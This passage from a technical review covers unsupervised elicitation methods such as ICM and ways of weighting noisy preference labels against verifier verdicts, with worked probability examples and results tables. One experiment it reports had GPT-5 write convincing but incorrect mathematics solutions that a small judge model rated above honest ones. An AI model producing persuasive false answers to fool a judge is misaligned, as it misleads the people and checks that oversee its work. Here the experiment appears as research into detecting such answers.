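A later paper, *eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* by Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, tested simpler methods on the same datasets and credits the rules with more of the improvement. Fabien Roger worked on both papers. Prompts containing randomly labelled examples closed 53% to 93% of the gap between a model with no examples and one with many gold-labelled examples. Combining the rules with bootstrapping, which feeds the model's predictions back to it as examples for the next round, closed 83% to 100% of the gap without any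 search for mutually predictable labels. On Alpaca and GSM8K, training on the model's initial predictions nearly matched training on gold labels once the rules had removed the contradictions.

Forcing a choice between two contradictory claims can improve accuracy by cancelling a bias towards one label. Suppose the model gives "A is better than B" a 60% chance of being True and "B is better than A" a 70% chance. Judged separately, both claims would be labelled True. A rule that allows only the more probable claim selects B, and any general tendency to answer True cancels out because it raised both figures.

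Shrivastava and colleagues also found a flaw in the TruthfulQA test. Wen and colleagues describe a rule that different answers can't both be true, but the method grouped answers by their gold labels and required every answer in a group to get the same label. For a question about the biggest European city that doesn't host its national government, London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg had to be all True or all False. A model that recognizes one as wrong therefore labels the others correctly too, so the 90.9% score on TruthfulQA comes partly from the gold labels.

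They also could not reproduce ICM's results on two of the datasets, although they confirmed their settings with the original researchers. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%. On the gender task, it peaked at about 65% and fell to about 60%. Stopping at the peak would require gold labels to identify it. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) had more success in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*. They used ICM with four models to label everyday moral judgements and reached at least 81% accuracy with each. ICM did worst on utilitarian comparisons, where its accuracy with the smaller Llama model was 60%.

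The comparison with gold labels also depends on the size of the training set. When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the training sets from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, accuracy with gold labels rose by about 10 points, while the simpler unsupervised methods mostly gained nothing and some collapsed. The researchers did not test ICM at that size. They suggest that large sets of gold labels teach the model something new, whereas unsupervised methods only draw out what it has already learned.

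### Coherent labels and the wrong pattern

Wen and colleagues designed one task to make ICM fail. They built pairs of poems in which only one contained the word "sun", and counted that poem as better, to match the taste of an imagined person who loves poems about the sun. The model was told only to judge which poem was better, and ICM did no better than guessing. Its labels could be perfectly consistent and still wrong, because labels based on any taste can satisfy the consistency rule. ICM would have the same problem with a company policy that a model can't guess, such as OpenAI's preference for refusals without a US hotline number. A companion post, *Unsupervised Elicitation*, says that people still need to supply a task description or a written set of principles.

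A description may not be enough when another pattern stands out more. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava et al., 2026) tested this with bootstrapped prompting, a substitute for ICM that needs less compute, and with several probes, which read a model's internal activations. In one test, the model had to pick the correct solution to a mathematics problem from two options. The researchers added a line in which a professor endorsed one of them, chosen at random, and most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy. Unusual punctuation lowered accuracy by less than 5 points for most methods, and a change of tense by less than 2.

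Another test used a prompt about whether political statements were factually correct, but nearly every method produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy.

Canavan and colleagues also mixed mathematics problems with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method would have been confident only about the mathematics, but the methods were about equally confident on both, and bootstrapped prompting came to mark all politically liberal answers as correct, according to *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a summary of the work. For preference data, this means that a method could produce coherent labels that confidently mark one answer as better when people only differ in taste.

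The third challenge was unbalanced data. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe computer commands, the unsupervised methods were poor at telling malicious commands from safe ones. Combining several probes or adding labels from an easier task helped in some tests, but not reliably. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures can go unnoticed because people would use these methods where they have no correct labels to test them against.

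Coherence also affects how well a model learns from labels. Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, used ICM to infer the opinions of different countries and political groups, then gave a model the inferred labels as examples. On questions about national opinion, the model was 71.7% accurate with these labels and 71.2% accurate with labels from real surveys. They also scrambled some labels to produce a set that was equally accurate but less coherent. With that set, the model's accuracy was about eight points lower, no better than with no examples. Scattered errors make the pattern in the labels harder to learn than errors that fit the pattern. For the same reason, coherence would make the bias in a biased set of labels easier to learn.

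With ICM, accuracy did not rise significantly for Nigeria or Russia, and it fell for Brazil. Mahbub and colleagues found that human labels helped more when people answered the questions ICM was least certain about than when they answered arbitrary ones. Focusing on uncertain questions is a sensible use of a limited budget, but it won't catch mistakes the model is confident about.

### Reasoning shortcuts

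A closely related failure occurs in neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with logical rules. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) calls it a reasoning shortcut, in which a model reaches correct final answers and obeys every rule but assigns wrong meanings to the steps in between. In the paper's example, a car must stop for a pedestrian or a red light. If the network labels pedestrians as red lights, the car still stops every time, so its accuracy doesn't expose the error. The error becomes dangerous if a new rule lets the car pass a red light in an emergency when nobody is on the road, because the car could then mistake a pedestrian for a red light and keep driving.

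*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) gives an example with four images, each showing a different digit from 0 to 3. The rules require the first and last digits to add up to 3, and the middle two to add up to 3. Of the 24 ways to assign the digits, eight satisfy both rules, but only one is correct. Labeling the second image as a 1 leaves two possible assignments. (The paper gives four, which is the count if images may share a digit.) Labeling the first or last image as well leaves only the correct one.

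Preference labels have the same problem. Three answers to the pens question might be a short correct one, a longer wrong one and a very long wrong one. Choosing a winner for each of the three pairs gives eight possible sets of labels. The rule that preferences must not run in a circle excludes two of these. The other six each rank the answers in a different order, and one of them ranks the longest answer first and the correct one last. Ranking answers by any single number, such as length or how confident they sound, always produces labels that satisfy both consistency rules, so these rules cannot expose a shared bias toward length or confidence, however many pairs they cover. A verifier's rule that the correct answer must beat the wrong ones would cut the six rankings to two.

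*Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) distinguishes two ways a model can obey the rules without learning the intended concept. It can satisfy them trivially or with the wrong concept. Both can happen in ICM. The rule that two different answers can't both be true excludes marking everything True, but it permits marking everything False. Requiring exactly one winner in each comparison excludes that too, but the model can still pick winners by the wrong concept, such as length.

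Trusted labels can rule out a wrong concept only if they cover examples where the right and wrong concepts lead to different labels, such as the pens pair.

### The theoretical defence

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, set out to explain why methods like ICM work at all. They define the coherence of a set of answers $a_1, \dots, a_n$ as the log-probability that a model gives to the whole set, one answer after another:

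$$\chi = \sum_{k=1}^{n} \log_2 P(a_k \mid a_1, \dots, a_{k-1})$$

ICM's score is close to this, but it predicts each label from all the others instead of only the earlier ones. The negative of $\chi$ is the number of bits needed to write the set down using the model's predictions, so a coherent set has a short description. An answer the model gives a 50% chance takes one bit, and one it gives a 90% chance takes about 0.15.

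Short descriptions matter because a simple pattern that fits some known answers is less likely to fit them by accident. Suppose there are $N$ trusted labels, chosen at random. Qiu and colleagues prove that, with probability $1-\delta$, a set's accuracy on all the questions differs from its accuracy on the trusted ones by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{-2\chi + \log_2 e + \log_2(1/\delta)}{2N}}$$

With 1,000 trusted labels and 95% confidence, the limit is about 11 percentage points for a set that takes 10 bits and 32 points for one that takes 100 bits. Without trusted labels, the theorem gives no limit. It therefore supports using coherence in addition to correct labels, whereas ICM uses none for the task.

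Qiu and colleagues argue that the pretrained model already contains the correct labels, in everything it learned from text. They prove that the model with the best worst-case guarantee is the one whose predictions are closest in KL divergence to the process that generates the true answers, and they argue that a pretrained model is the closest available. They acknowledge that a better worst-case guarantee doesn't mean better results in typical cases, and that they have not compared coherence with other ways of favouring simple patterns. Their claim that coherence alone can replace a combination of coherence and known answers is a conjecture.

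Qiu and colleagues ran small experiments that are relevant to persuasive mistakes. They asked GPT-5 for honest solutions to hard mathematics problems and for solutions that were "incorrect but convincing". A judge model with 0.6 billion parameters assigned higher probabilities to the deceptive solutions when it evaluated each one alone. The honest solutions scored higher when the measure was how much related solutions helped to predict one another. A false argument can look plausible by itself and still fit badly with others on the same topic. The researchers don't know whether the result would hold for mistakes that arise naturally.

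In a second experiment, a 1-billion-parameter model revised its answers to 100 mathematics problems over 40 rounds, each time using some of its other answers as examples. Average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6%. The best round in each run averaged 45.9%, and accuracy declined afterwards, although picking the best round in hindsight exaggerates the decline. The researchers recommend stopping early to avoid too much optimization, but choosing when to stop again requires some way to measure accuracy.

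One objection is that a set of beliefs can be coherent and false, as conspiracy theories often are. Qiu and colleagues reply that a conspiracy theory would score poorly because it contradicts so much of the text a model was trained on. This reply is convincing for arithmetic, since a claim that twelve pens cost 24 dollars conflicts with many other sums, but it is weaker for errors that are common in the training text. Shrivastava and colleagues expect simple unsupervised methods to fail in such cases, and Qiu and colleagues leave open whether a model's training contains enough information to identify the right set of beliefs.

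## One contradicted preference under each method

A mathematics problem has two proposed answers, A and B, exactly one of which is correct. A rater who is right 80% of the time prefers A, but a checker rejects A and accepts B. This example is invented, but the checkers' error rates used below are measured. If A and B are equally likely to be correct beforehand, the rater's vote gives A 4-to-1 odds of being correct, or a probability of 0.80.

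### The penalty that overturns a label

Posterior regularization can apply the rule that the accepted answer should win, with a penalty $\rho$ for breaking it. The projection multiplies the probability of A by $e^{-\rho}$ and rescales. If $p$ is A's probability before the projection and $q$ is its probability afterwards, then

$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{p}{1-p}\,e^{-\rho}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \ln\frac{q}{1-q} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p} - \rho$$

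The term $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ is the label's log-odds, here $\ln 4$, or about 1.39. A stops being the more probable answer when the right-hand side falls below zero, so a rule overturns a label when its penalty exceeds the label's log-odds. In the example, A's probability falls from 0.80 to 0.60 at a penalty of 1, to 0.50 at 1.39, and to 0.03 at 5, the penalty Chen and colleagues used on crowd labels.

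These figures assume that the designer requires the rule to hold with certainty. If the designer requires only that B have a probability of at least 0.90, the projection stops at a multiplier of $e^{-3.58}$, which leaves A at 0.10, and a larger penalty has no further effect. Chen and colleagues also train on a mixture of the original and projected posteriors. At a penalty of 5, this mixture would favour B only if the projected posterior made up more than 39% of it.

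Constraint-driven learning has the same threshold, but it would switch from A to B all at once.

### A penalty calculated from error rates

Bayesian weighting replaces the chosen penalty with a calculation based on how often the checker accepts right answers and how often it accepts wrong ones. For math_reward, the strictest checker that Tao and colleagues tested, these rates were 10.1% and 0.3%. We assume that the checker's two verdicts are independent once we know which answer is correct.

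If B is correct, the checker rejects A 99.7% of the time and accepts B 10.1% of the time. If A is correct, it rejects A 89.9% of the time and accepts B 0.3% of the time. The ratio of the two joint probabilities measures how strongly the verdicts favour B:

$$\frac{0.997 \times 0.101}{0.899 \times 0.003} = \frac{0.997}{0.899} \times \frac{0.101}{0.003} \approx 1.1 \times 34 \approx 37$$

The rater's odds of 4 to 1 for A become 4 to 37, so A's probability is about 0.10. Posterior regularization gives the same probability with a penalty of $\ln 37$, or about 3.6. The log-odds rule therefore still applies, but the penalty now comes from measured error rates.

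Nearly all of the evidence comes from the checker accepting B. Its rejection of A shifts the odds against A by only about 1.1 to 1, because this checker also rejects most correct answers. That rejection alone would leave A's probability at about 0.78. If the checker had crashed before judging B, a designer who still applied a penalty of 5 would have reversed a label that was probably correct.

The balance between the two verdicts varies by checker. This table repeats the calculation with other rates from Tao and colleagues' test. The last two columns suppose that a developer has 1,000 pairs like this one, each with a label from an 80% reliable rater, and reverses every label the checker contradicts:

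| Checker | Rejection of A alone | Acceptance of B alone | Both verdicts | Probability left for A | Wrong labels corrected | Right labels spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| math_reward | 1.1 to 1 | 34 to 1 | 37 to 1 | 0.10 | 20 | 2 |
| Math-Verify library | 1.6 to 1 | 24 to 1 | 39 to 1 | 0.09 | 76 | 8 |
| general-verifier | 1.9 to 1 | 7.9 to 1 | 15 to 1 | 0.22 | 93 | 25 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, score of 1 or more | 6.5 to 1 | 2.0 to 1 | 13 to 1 | 0.24 | 98 | 31 |

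The first two checkers provide almost equally strong evidence when they contradict a rater, but math_reward contradicts raters much less often. It rejects both answers in about 90% of pairs, so it leaves most of the rater's 200 errors uncorrected. The other three methods would each raise the number of correct labels by about 67, even though AceMath-7B-RM changes roughly four times as many labels from right to wrong as the Math-Verify library does.

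The ratio of 37 to 1 is uncertain because the 0.3% rate comes from a single wrong answer accepted out of about 364. A true rate of 1.5% would also be compatible with that result, and the verdicts would then favour B by only about 7 to 1 and leave A at 0.35. The checker in HERO accepted no wrong answers in the same test, so the formula would make its acceptance infinitely strong evidence. A developer should treat a measured rate of zero as a small positive one.

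A single mistake in the answer key can also make both verdicts wrong. If the key is wrong and happens to match B, the checker rejects the right answer and accepts the wrong one. If this happens for one problem in ten, even a program that compares answers with the key perfectly would favour B by only 9 to 1, which leaves A at 0.31. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a set of programming problems, were wrong.

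### Three raters against the checker

If three independent raters prefer A, their votes give odds of $4^3$, or 64 to 1, in its favor. These outweigh math_reward's odds of 37 to 1 against A, so A's probability is about 0.63. A hand-set penalty of 5 would still reverse the label, because it exceeds the raters' combined log-odds of $\ln 64$, or 4.16.

Multiplying the three votes is correct only if the raters make mistakes independently. Suppose the wrong answer is so well presented on 10% of pairs that it fools every rater. On the other pairs, each rater errs independently 11% of the time, so each is still right 80% of the time. When B is correct, all three raters prefer A about 10.1% of the time, almost always because the presentation fooled them all. When A is correct, all three prefer it about 63% of the time. Their agreement therefore multiplies the odds on A by only about 6 instead of 64,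 and A's probability is 0.14. Adding raters would hardly help, since the majority verdict of a very large group would multiply the odds by at most 9.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much such overlap costs. Kohli asked nine language models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using items that 100 people had labelled. If $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, a panel of $k$ judges is worth about

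$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

independent votes. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth 2.2 votes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. On a test that asks which of two answers is better, the nine models were worth 2.0 votes.

Kohli estimated that panels of ten people were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes. With the same correlations, three people would be equivalent to about 2.3 to 2.6. That would roughly lower A's probability from 0.63 to between 0.38 and 0.49, so the checker's choice would narrowly win. With three AI judges as correlated as Kohli's, the probability would fall to about 0.2. The figures for people treat annotators as interchangeable and come from a different task, so they show only that moderate correlation is enough to change the outcome here.

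### Adding points and using a gate

Suppose a reward model, which doesn't store the rater's label itself, has learned from many similar labels to score A 1.39 points above B. In the Bradley-Terry model, that gap corresponds to odds of 4 to 1. An additive reward of 1 point for the accepted answer, B, reduces A's lead to 0.39, which corresponds to a 0.60 probability that A is preferred. Posterior regularization with a penalty of 1 gives the same result, because differences between Bradley-Terry scores are log-odds.

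OpenAI's safety rewards are also sums, but the developers fit the weights until the answer that ranks higher under the rules leads by at least one point. In this example, the rules would have to add 2.39 points to B.

HERO's gate puts B first however far ahead the reward model scores A. With one rater and math_reward, the gate and the Bayesian calculation choose the same answer. They differ when three independent raters prefer A, because A is then more likely to be correct but the gate still puts B first. They also differ in how certain the model becomes. Training on both possible labels, weighted by their Bayesian probabilities, gives best-fitting scores that put B about 2.2 points ahead. If the label is reversed completely, the training loss keeps falling as B's lead grows, however large that lead becomes.

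### Using the model's scores or other labels

Margin-based correction does not use the checker's verdicts. Under the main settings that Cho and colleagues used for PLC-DPO, 70% of the loss supports B if the model's margin for A is one standard deviation below the average margin, and 93% supports A if it is one standard deviation above.

Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, give each label its own reliability $w$. If the model gives the recorded preference a probability of $p$, their method, RW-DPO, assumes that the chance of seeing that label is

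$$w\,p + (1-w)(1-p)$$

At a weight of 1, the method trains on the label as given, as DPO does. At one half, the label has no effect on training, and at 0 the method trains on the opposite label. Every label starts with a weight of 1, and a penalty discourages lower weights, so the weight stays at 1 if the model's ranking matches the label or contradicts it only mildly.

With the settings that Luo and colleagues used for language models, a label that the model contradicts by one standard deviation keeps a weight of about 0.90. The strongest contradiction lowers the weight to about 0.54, so these settings reweight labels but never reverse them. On our pair, the label would still favour A, though perhaps only weakly.

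Luo and colleagues also proved a limit on what any method can infer from one label. Even if the true gap $d$ between two answers is known, and labels are equally likely to be sound or reversed, the best possible test for a reversed label is wrong with a probability of

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{|d|}}$$

Under the Bradley-Terry model, raters choose the worse answer 20% of the time when the score gap is 1.39, so an unexpected choice isn't proof of a reversed label. Identifying every reversed label in a dataset of 20,000 would require gaps of around 10 points. A second source of evidence, such as a checker, doesn't have this limit.

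A consistency rule is even less informative about a single pair. The rule that A and B can't each be better than the other allows either to win, so the probability that A is better stays at 0.80. Now suppose equally reliable raters also prefer B to a third answer, C, and C to A. The three labels form a circle, so at least one must be wrong if preferences are consistent. Excluding both circular sets of labels lowers the probability that A is better than B from 0.80 to 0.60. The probabilities for the other two labels fall by the same amount, so the rule can't identify the mistake. Internal coherence maximization instead discards the rater's label and chooses the winner that best fits the model's other labels.

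### The methods compared

This table summarizes the outcomes. The two methods that use a reward model assume that it puts A 1.39 points ahead:

| Method | What counts as evidence | What happens to the label | Who sets the strength | If the rule is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior regularization | The rater's vote and the rule | Reweighted, and reversed if the penalty exceeds 1.39 | The designer, through a penalty or target | It reverses correct labels with log-odds below the penalty |
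| Bayesian weighting | The vote and both verdicts, with their error rates | Reweighted, which here favours B at 0.90 | Measured or estimated error rates | More votes can outweigh it, if the error rates are accurate |
| Rater model with logic rules | Several votes, a classifier's prediction and the rule | Reweighted or reversed, depending on the votes | The designer, using examples with known answers | It can also lower the estimated reliability of good raters |
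| Additive reward | Reward-model and checker scores | Kept in the data; A still ranks first after 1 point for B | The designer, through fixed weights | A large reward-model lead can outweigh it |
| Gate | The verdicts first, then reward-model scores | Kept in the data, but B ranks first | The designer, by making the verdict final | No reward-model score can put the right answer first |
| PLC-DPO | The model's margin | Reversed if the margin is low enough | The designer, through preset constants | It uses no rule, but the model may share the raters' errors |
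| RW-DPO | The model's margin | Reweighted, but never reversed at the settings for language models | The designer, with some tuning on held-out labels | The same problem as PLC-DPO |
| Consistency rule | Other labels, and sometimes the model's predictions | Unchanged for a single pair | Usually a hard rule | It forces an order on answers that people may rank differently |

### Experiments on reversing, discarding and reweighting

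Researchers have compared these treatments on preference labels, but without using a correctness rule as evidence against a label. PLC-DPO did better when it could reverse labels than when it only reduced their weight. However, Cho and colleagues measured this on four benchmarks they chose because they showed the clearest differences between versions, and on one of them, UltraFeedback, the gap was only about two points.

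Luo and colleagues compared RW-DPO with PLC-DPO on UltraFeedback, using the same 1.5-billion-parameter model. They reversed 10%, 20% or 30% of about 20,000 labels at random and measured how often a reward model preferred the results to those of DPO trained on the original labels:

| Labels reversed | DPO | PLC-DPO | RW-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 53.8% | 52.8% |
| 10% | 45.9% | 53.7% | 53.4% |
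| 20% | 41.7% | 54.2% | 53.7% |
| 30% | 34.5% | 54.0% | 55.1% |

Reducing the weight of suspect labels worked as well as reversing them, with averages of 54.1% and 54.0% across the three noise levels. But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of reversal, since the methods also differ in which labels they change. RW-DPO directed 26% to 51% of its correction at the labels that the noise had reversed, while PLC-DPO spread its correction almost evenly over all labels. PLC-DPO still did equally well, which suggests that some of its benefit comes from making DPO less confident in general. Both methods also improved on DPO when no labels had been reversed.

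Random reversals are also easier to correct than errors that follow a pattern. In simulations where errors depended on a feature unrelated to the true preference, RW-DPO estimated the direction of people's preferences only slightly better than DPO. The average error was 0.57 for RW-DPO and 0.59 for DPO, compared with 0.15 for training on correct labels.

Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared reversing suspect labels with discarding them. One of their methods marked a label as suspect when a majority of six reward models disagreed with it. On all four preference datasets, a separate reward model gave higher scores to models trained without the suspect pairs than to models trained on the original data. Reversing the labels led to lower scores than no cleaning on three of the four. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, the average score was 6.3 without cleaning, 8.5 after removal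 and 3.2 after reversal.

To find out why, Yeh and Li read 50 suspect examples from HelpSteer2. Many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions that supplied no product data. Both answers to such a prompt were likely to be generic or invented, so reversing the label only taught the model to prefer the other bad answer. Some of the suspect labels were correct.

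These problems are less serious for our pair, because we know that one of the two answers is correct, and the checker's acceptance is strong evidence of which one. Discarding the pair would waste that evidence. If the checker had only rejected A, it would be a mistake to discard or reverse the label, since A would still be correct 78% of the time.

### Estimating a rule's strength from data

Several recent methods estimate how much to trust a checker or a label, instead of leaving the choice to a designer. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) describes Weaver, which uses the agreement between several imperfect verifiers to estimate their accuracy with few known answers, then combines their verdicts into a probability that an answer is correct. The accuracy estimates could supply the error rates that the Bayesian calculation needs. *Aggregating LLM-Based Weak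 Verifiers for Spatial Layout Generation* (2026) compares Weaver with simpler approaches, including a regression that learns each verifier's weight from a small set of correctly labelled examples. According to this paper, Weaver assumes the verifiers differ enough in how they vote.

Kohli's results show why that assumption matters. The Dawid-Skene rater model, which also relies on agreement, was slightly less accurate than majority vote on two of the three datasets about sentences. Across all four datasets, neither that model nor weights based on known accuracy recovered more than 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors.

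*Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) learns weights for the preference labels themselves. It allows the chance of an error to depend on the pair and on which answer is really better. In its analysis, only the ratio between the weights for the two possible labels has to be right, as with the 37 to 1 ratio in the Bayesian calculation.

When the strength can't be estimated, testing several values can help. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) trained models on their own majority answers to mathematics problems, giving extra votes to answers that passed a check by computer code. The labels came from models rather than people, but the most popular answer could still conflict with the check. With a weight of five votes, one model's accuracy on a competition test rose from 15.8%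 to 20.8%, and a weight of two did almost as well. Counting only the answers that passed was less reliable, because the check was right just 73% of the time.
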